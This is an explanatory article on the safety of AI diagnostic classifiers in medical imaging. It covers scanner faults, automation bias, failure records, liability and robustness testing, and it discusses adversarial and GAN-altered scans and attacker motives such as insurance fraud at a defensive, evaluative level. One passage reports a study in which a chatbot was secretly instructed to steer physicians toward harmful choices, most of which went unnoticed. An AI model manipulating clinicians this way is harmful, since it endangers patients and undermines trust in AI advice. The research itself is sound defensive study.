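*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways of using AI in screening. The AI can sort examinations by risk, replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, or advise a radiologist before they decide. A clinic could also let the AI decide alone.

The most cautious use of a classifier is to sort images by urgency. The FDA's *TPLC*, a database of medical devices, defines triage software as a tool that puts urgent images in front of a clinician and passes on nothing else from its analysis. A missed finding therefore delays the reading of the scan. If 40 brain scans are waiting and a radiologist needs six minutes for each, a patient with a bleed waits almost four hours at the back of the queue. A false alarm delays every patient behind it by six minutes.

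The radiologist still reads every scan, though perhaps not with the same care. In the screening example, only 6 of the 8,952 people whom the classifier clears have cancer, or about 1 in 1,500. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it gets rarer. After the fault, the low-priority pile contains 30 cancers instead of 6, and the readers have no reason to look harder. Chen and colleagues, whose study Diagnostic Imaging (2025) covered two months later, are less worried. The cancers the AI missed were commonly small, and they think radiologists can probably trust its low-risk results in annual screening. But a corrupted image might hide larger cancers too.

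When the classifier is used as a second reader, a radiologist also reads each image. If either reader can send a patient for more tests, a cancer goes undetected only when both miss it. If the radiologist finds 80% of cancers and makes mistakes unrelated to the classifier's, the two together would miss about one cancer before the fault and six after it. This estimate is optimistic because both readers see the same corrupted image. False alarms create work for the radiologist, and those the radiologist can't rule out lead to more imaging and sometimes a biopsy.

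If the classifier decides alone, all 30 people with missed cancers go home reassured, and their next chance of a diagnosis is at the next screening round or when symptoms appear. All 994 healthy people with false alarms go on to further tests. There are 18 false alarms for every cancer found, or 33 after the fault. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a review of FDA records by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists a product that already diagnoses retinal disease autonomously.

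### One fault, many patients

A classifier with fixed parameters tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar image, whereas a tired radiologist's mistakes vary from day to day. If the screening programme has five scanners and one develops the fault, about 12 of the 60 people with cancer are scanned on it, and the classifier misses 6 of them instead of 1. Sensitivity across the programme falls only from 90% to 82%, so auditors reviewing the year's results could easily attribute the drop to chance.

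A bad software update can do more damage and be just as hard to detect. If it introduced the original fault at 100 hospitals, each screening 10,000 people a year, the classifier would miss 2,400 more cancers a year. Each hospital would have only 24 of them, about one a fortnight, and many would be discovered months or years later.

Faults in scanner software can corrupt images. Beudamed, a third-party site that copies recall notices, describes a CT fault that can set the software's estimate of the patient's size to zero. The scanner may then use too little radiation, producing noisy images unless the operator notices. Iversen (2026), in *GE Healthcare recalls Omni Legend PET systems due to image artifact issue*, reports a software flaw that intermittently put streaks into PET scans. Any classifier that received images from these scanners would have had to handle these defects, even though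 the classifier itself had not changed.

### Whether doctors notice a bad image

Doctors know to be careful with a grainy scan, but image enhancement can remove that visible sign of poor quality. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI scan and reconstructed the image from a quarter and then an eighth of the data, using both a conventional method and a neural network. Both methods showed the lesion with a quarter of the data, but neither did with an eighth. The conventional image made from an eighth looked so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, while the network's image looked good enough for a diagnosis. Its pixel error was even lower than that of the conventional image made from a quarter of the data, which did show the lesion.

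Delfino and colleagues at the FDA also describe two cases involving real patients. In a liver CT study by Jensen and colleagues, readers rated low-dose images with AI reconstruction slightly higher in quality than standard images (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). However, they found only 136 of 161 metastases in the low-dose images, compared with 159 in the standard ones. The lower dose may explain some or all of the difference. In the other case, neural network reconstruction produced false signs of cartilage damage in the hip of a 30-year-old man.

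### Automation bias

Even when the image is good, a wrong suggestion from a computer can mislead the person reading it through automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

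| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean more unnecessary tests.

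The effect may not be the same size in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated. The system first gave ten correct answers, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and was then wrong 30% of the time. The study compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

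In the screening example, seeing the classifier's wrong output would undo much of the protection a human reader provides. After the fault, the classifier misses 30 cancers. Readers would miss about 9 of those if they hadn't seen its output, and about 18 if they had. The real numbers could be quite different, because the two miss rates come from a small test in which the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases and all the readers did the unaided round first.

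False alarms had the opposite effect in this experiment. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that the marks came with scores, and a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's highest suspicion score was 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. False alarms did mislead inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They rated 63% of the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

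In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists still detected breast cancer more accurately overall with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but a cancer it has missed lies in the part that gets less attention. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane thinks the eye-tracking data explain the drop in sensitivity in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The readers looked around slightly less, but a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second seems too small to account for losing nearly half their sensitivity. They may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the AI's output, which would help in either case.

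Conversational AI also provides some indirect evidence. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians make decisions about neurological intensive care cases with a chatbot's help. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards harmful options in some cases and correct ones in others. The physicians chose the harmful option 49% of the time with the hostile version and 2% of the time with the helpful one, and experience gave no clear protection. A diagnostic classifier cannot produce arguments for its output as a chatbot can, so the 49% is weak evidence about imaging. The more relevant finding is that 141 of the 190 specialists who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version reported nothing unusual about it.

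### Altered scans

The perturbations in earlier sections leave the visible anatomy unchanged, so a radiologist can still see a tumour that the classifier missed. An attacker can also change the anatomy itself. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used generative adversarial networks, which are trained to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from others. Among the mammograms that the study's classifier had diagnosed correctly, the changes reversed the diagnosis for 42 of 44 with cancer and 209 of 319 without, or 69.1% in all.

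Cleaning the image would probably not prevent this. When the cancer is gone from the mammogram, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of what is left, and a denoiser has no noise to remove. Certified smoothing does not help much either, because it covers only small changes. Adversarial training can help if the training images include altered anatomy. Carey's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* describes a follow-up experiment by the same research group. Routine adversarial training on altered mammograms lowered the classifier's AUC on real ones from 66.8% to 41.2%. A modified method raised the AUC on altered mammograms from 46.1% to 63.7% and lowered it on real ones only to 63.0%. That is a clear improvement, but both scores are still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

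Zhou and colleagues then showed 436 mammograms, half of them altered, to five breast radiologists and asked which were real. The radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. After studying 100 real mammograms side by side with altered versions, two of the five did better on a new set of images, two did about the same, and the least experienced did worse, recognising 27% of the altered images instead of 44%.

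This test measured how well radiologists spot fakes, not how well they diagnose patients. They knew that some images might be fake, which a doctor would normally have no reason to suspect. But a doctor would often have the patient's earlier scans and notes, which could expose a tumour that had suddenly appeared or vanished.

*CT-GAN* (2019) tested diagnosis using CT scans with lung cancer added or removed. According to SecurityWeek, three radiologists unaware of the attack diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and called 94% of the scans with removed tumours healthy. After being told of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours. The warning helped much less with removed tumours, probably because they leave a suspicious radiologist nothing to examine. The altered scans also fooled a lung cancer screening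 model every time.

### Who might attack, and why

*CT-GAN* lists motives including insurance fraud, sabotaging research, stopping a political candidate and murder. Zhou and colleagues also mention insurance fraud, along with the temptation to get a favourable result in a clinical trial. Attackers with these motives would need quite different things.

Billing fraud is probably the attack best suited to a perturbation that nobody can see. A clinic that wants payment for unnecessary treatment already has the patient's scans and sends them to the insurer itself, so it can alter them without breaking into any system. If the insurer uses a classifier to check that the scans justify the treatment, the clinic has to fool only that classifier. The change must still be small in case a person looks at the scan later.

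Altering a few images could change the outcome of a clinical trial. In a hypothetical trial, 200 patients get a new drug and 200 get the old one, and software decides from scans whether each tumour has shrunk. If it counts 72 successes with the new drug and 60 with the old, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20). If an attacker made the software count eight more patients on the new drug as successes, the result would be 80 against 60, which is statistically significant (p = 0.04). However, the attacker would have to know who was getting which drug, and trials often conceal this.

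Someone who wants to harm a particular patient has a harder task, since a radiologist will usually look at the scan too. An invisible perturbation would affect only the software's classification, so this attacker would need to change the anatomy shown in the scan.

A strong sceptical argument against all of this is that anyone able to alter a scan has simpler options. A dishonest clinic can bill for treatment it never gave. A dishonest researcher can change the numbers in a spreadsheet. An intruder in a hospital's network can edit the written report, swap two patients' scans or lock every file and demand a ransom, and none of these takes knowledge of neural networks.

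The argument is mostly right for an intruder, although altering a scan has one advantage over altering a report. A doctor who doubts a report can check the images, but if the images are false, a second opinion is likely to repeat the mistake. The argument is weaker for people who supply the images themselves. The clinic in the fraud example has no network to break into, and it cannot simply invent a treatment if the insurer asks for scans as proof. This kind of attack becomes more attractive as software makes more decisions that no person checks.

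Carey reports that Shandong Wu, who led the mammogram research, called the risk "relatively low" in 2023. Wu thought this was partly because few people understood the models' weaknesses, and that the risk could grow as hospitals used more of these models.

### Recorded failures and recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and those 109 covered 935,063 units. Of all 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance.

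*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices, 30 of them in radiology, on a slightly different list of 903. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only products, so many of these recalls may have had little to do with a classifier. They had also recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in use, such as staff not using the software as the maker expected, compared with 3.6% of the others.

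The low rate for stand-alone software could mean that it rarely fails or that few people report its failures. Hardian Health found 244 such products, including 83 for triage, in categories with no recalls and no reports of harm or malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does list two reports about triage software, but that is still very few. Hardian Health blames under-reporting, which is more plausible than software that never fails, since even the healthy classifier in the screening example misses 6 cancers in every 10,000 people.

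The reports that do exist are hard to learn from. Babic and colleagues examined 943 of them, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%. None gave the location of the event. Two were reports of deaths, but according to the reports, neither death had a known connection with the device. The reports also don't show how often hospitals use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

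Individual reports can also be disputed. In June 2025 the FDA received one alleging that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, had mislabelled fetal body parts. According to MedBound Times, the report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not identify a safety issue. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received reports about dozens of other AI devices, including a heart monitor that had allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats.

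These records are little help in finding out whether anyone has attacked a diagnostic classifier. A successful attack would look like an ordinary wrong diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues' categories of recall causes don't include deliberate interference.

### Who is liable

When a doctor disagrees with a classifier and turns out to be wrong, a jury may hold the disagreement against the doctor. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors invented malpractice cases. 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a lung cancer, both of which the AI had flagged. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

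This gives doctors a legal reason to follow the classifier even when they think it is wrong. When it flags a patient, ordering another test is legally safer for the doctor than overruling it, although 95% of the people flagged in the screening example are healthy. A doctor who misses a cancer is in a better legal position if the classifier missed it too than if the classifier had flagged it. A fault that makes the classifier miss more cancers therefore also weakens the doctor's legal incentive to look again.

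Bernstein and colleagues found that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, and that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. But double-checking takes time that radiologists may not have.

There are few legal precedents so far. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently consider the physician more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that bought it or the regulator. That view fits poorly when the fault is in a scanner or a software update, because the vendor or the hospital is better placed to detect it than a doctor who sees one patient at a time. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations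 and performance data.

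## Testing robustness in the laboratory

Hospital records reveal so few failures that developers have to look for them before a diagnostic classifier reaches patients. For a classifier with a denoiser in front of it, a reasonable sequence of tests is:

1. State who the attacker is, what they know and how much they can change. Otherwise nobody can say which result would prove the developer wrong.
2. Measure sensitivity and specificity on clean images, with and without the denoiser. Only this step shows how many correct diagnoses the denoiser spoils in ordinary use.
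3. Add realistic corruption at several levels of severity. This shows how poor a scan has to be before the system fails, which attack tests with small budgets cannot show.
4. Run static attacks, computed on the classifier alone. The undefended classifier should fail, which confirms that the attack code works.
5. Run transfer attacks from other models. They show what an outsider could do, and they can expose a defence that merely hides its gradient.
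6. Run adaptive attacks on the denoiser and classifier together. These come closest to the worst case.
7. Report the results by disease and patient group, with margins of error. A good average can hide a group for which the system fails.

The attack steps draw on the advice of Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and of Tramèr and colleagues.

### The attacker and the clean images

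A usable description of the attacker covers their goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, the attacker might want a scan with cancer to pass as healthy, know the whole system, and be able to change each pixel by up to two grey levels. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each scan meet these conditions, but a denoiser's parameters do not, because replacing them means training and testing a new denoiser.

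Overall accuracy on clean images can hide much of the denoiser's effect. Suppose the denoiser corrects 20 of 1,000 diagnoses but introduces 30 new errors. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but 50 patients get a different diagnosis, and the new errors may all involve the same disease.

Developers should run both versions on the same images. The margin of error for the one-point difference is then about 1.4 points, because only the 50 changed diagnoses contribute to it. With two separate sets of 1,000 images, it would be about 2.7 points. Both margins are larger than the difference itself, so even a test on the same images would need more of them to establish that the drop was real.

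### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a set of test images with standard kinds of damage, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built one, *MedMNIST-C*, from 12 collections covering nine types of imaging. They matched the damage to the type of image. Tissue slides get stain deposits and air bubbles, breast ultrasound gets speckle, and skin images get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. Each corruption has five levels of severity.

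They trained five networks on the original images and tested them on both versions. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the 12 collections.

| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |

VGG-16 is only 1.6 points more accurate than the vision transformer on clean images, and it is 6.1 points less accurate on corrupted ones. A developer who chose by clean accuracy would still pick VGG-16.

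Some corruptions are harder than others for every network, so Di Salvo and colleagues also compare each network's losses with those of AlexNet, an older design. If E is a network's error on clean images and E₁ to E₅ are its errors at the five levels of a corruption, the relative error is

Σ(Eₛ − E) / Σ(Eₛ − E for AlexNet)

Averaged over corruptions and collections, this was 60% for the vision transformer and 166% for ResNet-50.

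In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on corrupted images. Training on the same corruptions as in the test raised its AUC on corrupted images by 9.2 points on average. When they left the tested type out of training, for example by training on noise and colour changes and testing on blur, the gain was 4.0 points. A standard set of random image changes, chosen without any medical knowledge, raised AUC by 3.9 points. Many denoiser studies, including Gondara's, trained and tested on the same kind of noise, so their results correspond to the test that gave the larger gain. A developer should use some kinds of corruption only for testing the denoiser.

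Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *MedFM-Robust*, with 40 corruptions, 28 of them specific to one type of imaging, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT. When they tested models that outline organs and lesions, 9 of the 15 most damaging corruptions were among these 28, and a benchmark designed for everyday photographs would have missed them.

Robustness also depended on how researchers adapted a model. Models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, lost about twice as much accuracy under corruption as fully retrained models. A hospital that adapts a product to its own scans should therefore repeat the corruption tests afterwards.

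Cui and colleagues graded the severity of each corruption by the corrupted image's structural similarity to the original, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. This puts different corruptions on one scale, but corruptions with the same score can harm the diagnosis to different degrees. Shifting a detailed image by a few pixels can lower its score a lot without hiding anything, while erasing a small lesion barely lowers it.

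### Counting random failures

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model still gives the correct answer after a random change to the image. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, write it, in essence, as

R(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y]

where δ is a random change from a stated distribution. To estimate R(x), a tester applies many such changes and counts how often the answer stays correct.

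On slides of bowel tissue, ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly more robust under motion blur, at 40.7%.

Averaged over a test set, this measure is the accuracy under random corruption. It is more informative for single images, because an average of 90% could mean that every image has a 10% chance of a wrong answer or that one image in ten always gets one. Repeating a blurred scan would often correct the error in the first case but never in the second. Zhang and colleagues consider the measure more relevant to practice than worst-case robustness, and this is reasonable for scanner faults. But the result depends on the distribution of corruptions that the tester chose, and a hospital's own scanners may produce a different kind of blur.

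A perfect score in a small test also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a developer takes scans of 300 patients, adds one random corruption to each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 300 trials produce no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 100 failures in a programme that reads 10,000 scans. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent. If a developer makes 300 images by corrupting each of ten scans thirty times, the trials are not independent because the images come from only ten patients.

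This limit does not apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. In the earlier weighted-sum example with a budget of 4/255, a random change typically moved the score by 0.0035, but changing the diagnosis required a shift of 0.4, 114 times as large. A tester could run 300 billion random trials without seeing a failure, while the attacker's change, with the same limit per pixel, works the first time. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

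*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models that classified digits and everyday images. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to random changes as well as to attacks. Methods designed for random changes gave higher accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training, but less protection against attacks. None of the models classified medical images.

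### Signs of a faulty attack test

When an attack fails, the defence may be good or the tester may have run the attack badly. Carlini and colleagues list checks for telling these apart. Most of them rely on the fact that an attacker can ignore any extra budget, time or information, so having more of these should never make the attack do worse.

Accuracy should therefore fall as the budget grows, and eventually reach zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every scan into the same plain grey image, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can swap in a scan of a patient with a different diagnosis. If accuracy levels off at 40% however large the budget, something is wrong with the attack. In Xu and colleagues' results for MedRDF, accuracy at one noise setting rose with the budget, which is another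 sign of a faulty attack.

PGD should succeed at least as often as single-step FGSM. If it does worse, its step size may be too large or its gradients may be misleading. Doubling the number of steps is another useful check, since a higher success rate means the original attack stopped too early.

A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack, because an attacker with full access could use the transferred perturbation too. If the transfer attack does better, or if random noise finds errors that the white-box attack missed, the defence is probably masking its gradient. If a defence uses random numbers, the tester should first fix those numbers and confirm that the attack then succeeds.

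Passing these checks does not prove that a test was strong enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could meet every recommendation on their list, and that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, did not meet them all. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 published defences they examined, even though the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for an older defence.

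Their attacks were simpler than the developers'. They targeted every part of the defence where possible, especially any processing before the classifier, and used a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to causing an error. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a good score on AutoAttack does not prove that a new denoiser is robust. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A developer who puts a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained classifier should therefore also test the classifier alone.

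### Reporting the results

Reporting average accuracy separately for each attack can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose one attack causes errors on scans 1 to 40 in a set of 100, and another causes errors on scans 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose either one for each scan can cause errors on 70 scans, leaving 30%. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image across all the attacks.

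The number of patients with each disease limits what a test can show. If a set of 1,000 chest X-rays includes 30 with a collapsed lung and the system finds 27 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. If it found 270 out of 300, the interval would be 86% to 93%. Dividing the 30 patients by age or sex would leave too few in each group to estimate sensitivity precisely.

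Separate results for each patient group are particularly important for denoisers. Heavier patients tend to have noisier CT scans, so a denoiser has more to change in them. An average over all patients could hide a loss of sensitivity in this group.

### Sixteen studies of chest X-rays

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021, including those by Finlayson, Ma and Xue and their colleagues. Each paper used only one collection of chest X-rays. Nine tested only two-category classifiers, and nine tested only one network architecture. Only five went beyond white-box attacks, and only two considered a strong defence. Most used a potentially strong attack such as PGD, but with few steps and small perturbation budgets.

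Ghamizi and colleagues then ran a broader test with seven networks, 18 diseases and images from three collections. Six of the networks shared an architecture and differed only in their training images. The main attack was PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255. Accuracy varied widely with the test images. A network trained on the NIH collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, kept 13.8% accuracy on NIH images, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images.

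An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so they also measured top-k accuracy, the fraction of the k highest-ranked labels that the prediction and the correct answer share. If the correct top three are effusion, atelectasis and infiltration, and the network predicts effusion, infiltration and pneumonia, its top-3 accuracy is 2/3.

They also proposed a risk score for attacks that push the network towards an implausible diagnosis. The score is the sum of the probabilities the network gives to each disease, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is high for diseases that rarely occur with the network's original diagnosis. For example, infiltration often occurs with atelectasis (weight 0.1, say) but rarely with a collapsed lung (weight 0.9). If the original diagnosis was infiltration and the network gives atelectasis 80% and a collapsed lung 10% after the attack, the risk is 0.17. With the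 two probabilities reversed, the risk is 0.73.

The table gives results on NIH images for the six networks with the same architecture. The accuracies are for the ordinary white-box attack, and the risk scores are for one version of the attack towards implausible diagnoses.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Risk (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% | 0.18 |
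| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% | 0.20 |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% | 0.28 |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% | 0.25 |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% | 0.24 |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.8% | 32.1% | 0.23 |

The PadChest network has the highest top-3 accuracy and the worst risk score. The CheXpert network scores lowest on both accuracy measures but has the second-best risk score.

Both new measures have weaknesses. If an X-ray shows only one disease, two of its "top three" correct labels are diseases that the patient doesn't have, so top-3 accuracy partly measures arbitrary matches. Picking three of the 18 labels at random would score 16.7% on average. The risk score doesn't count missed diseases, so a network that gave every disease a probability near zero would have almost no risk even though it missed every case.

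Ghamizi and colleagues argue that their results refute earlier claims that PGD always succeeds against chest X-ray classifiers, but their test shows two of the signs of a faulty attack. Top-1 accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the attack's budget grew, which they attribute to too few steps. Against the network trained on all three collections, the white-box attack was also weaker than attacks transferred from the other networks, leaving 4.8% top-1 accuracy compared with about 2.4%.

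A simpler explanation for some of these figures may be that the NIH network had a top-1 accuracy of about 16% even on clean images and the attacks hardly affected it. Its accuracy under transferred attacks was between 15.7% and 15.8%, whichever network the attacks came from. Ghamizi and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.79 for every network but no top-k accuracy on clean images, so their results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

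### A stress test with short attacks

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) tested four small networks on seven collections of medical images, with only 50 training images per category. ZACH-ViT is a vision transformer that ignores where each patch lies in the image. ABMIL, which takes a weighted average of the patches, came closest to ZACH-ViT's performance under attack. For each network, the table gives the share of its clean score that it kept, averaged over the collections.

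| Network | Corruption | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABMIL | 96% | 31% | 30% |
| ZACH-ViT | 92% | 23% | 18% |

ABMIL's score fell less partly because it started lower. On clean blood cell images, ABMIL scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ZACH-ViT scored 0.60. Under corruption, ABMIL scored 0.21 and ZACH-ViT was still far ahead at 0.56. Across the seven collections, ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on clean images, under corruption and under FGSM, while ABMIL had the best average rank under PGD.

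ABMIL's lead under PGD may not hold under a longer attack. The PGD attack had only ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. A pixel needs eight steps to cross its permitted range, so the attack has little room to correct a pixel that it first moved in the wrong direction. The largest budget in this study was 8/255. At that budget, Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on everyday photographs may need 100 or even 1,000 steps. Ghamizi and colleagues found that five steps did about as well as 50, but only at a budget of 0.5/255.

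PGD did barely more damage to ABMIL than FGSM, although it lowered ZACH-ViT's share from 23% to 18%. One step may have been enough to find nearly the worst change for ABMIL, or its gradient may have steered the longer attack in the wrong direction. Running more steps, or transferring perturbations from ZACH-ViT to ABMIL, would help distinguish these explanations. The published scores are averages over four budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255, so they don't show whether performance fell to zero at 8/255.

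Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero acknowledge that they did not try stronger or adaptive attacks. PGD did at least target the whole system, because these networks have no denoiser. The image collections also lack the patient information needed to compare results between demographic groups, so tests that use only these collections cannot complete the last step of the sequence.

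## Clinical evidence, regulation and monitoring

Laboratory tests use images chosen and labelled in advance. Before a clinic relies on a diagnostic classifier, it also needs evidence from other hospitals, live scans, the doctors who will see the output, and patients' outcomes. American and European rules call for some of this evidence, but neither sets a minimum robustness score.

### Other hospitals and other scanners

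In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial classifier on past mammograms from a British screening programme with 55,916 women. The programme had called back 5% of them for more tests. The classifier would have called back 48% with a threshold fixed in advance, and 13% after the researchers adjusted the threshold to local images.

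An upgrade to the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled the share of women the classifier flagged, although the classifier had not changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the classifier would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

AUC could easily have failed to show this problem, because it depends only on how the scores rank the images and stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. An outside test should therefore also report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use.

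### Learning the scanner instead of the disease

A classifier can also score well by recognising which machine made the image. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The researchers examined four machines of the same model and used calf scans of 295 people taken with two of them. About half of these people had peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs).

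Each machine left its own marks, such as streaks from broken sensors or rings of noise. The researchers applied five corrections, including noise reduction, and most of the visible marks faded, but a network could still tell the two machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 even on a patch 3 millimetres wide when it had images at several laser wavelengths. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

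The researchers then trained disease classifiers on sets of scans in which illness was correlated with the scanning machine to different degrees. If both machines scanned the same number of people, and 75% of those on one machine were ill but only 25% on the other, the correlation would be 0.5. A classifier that used only the machine's identity would be right 75% of the time on these scans, but it would do no better than guessing at a hospital with one machine and equal numbers of ill and healthy people.

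Bender and colleagues' classifiers behaved partly like this program. When trained on scans with a correlation of 0.5 between machine and illness, they did well on test scans with the same correlation and got worse as it weakened or reversed. The bias was already evident at a training correlation of 0.25, where 62.5% of one machine's scans and 37.5% of the other's came from ill patients. Classifiers trained on balanced scans showed no significant bias.

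The two machines were different versions of the same model, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart. But Bender and colleagues warn that a single machine can cause the same problem, because its sensors wear out and its software changes. If a hospital scans its patients one year and its healthy volunteers the next, a classifier may learn to distinguish the years of the scans rather than signs of disease.

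The five corrections did not remove such clues, so a denoiser might not either. It could even add a clue if only some hospitals used it. Developers can check by training a network to identify the scanner and by comparing the classifier's sensitivity on each machine.

### Running silently

In a silent trial, the system processes live scans alongside normal care without showing clinicians its output, so it cannot harm anyone. The trial tests the system on the data that the hospital's scanners and software actually send.

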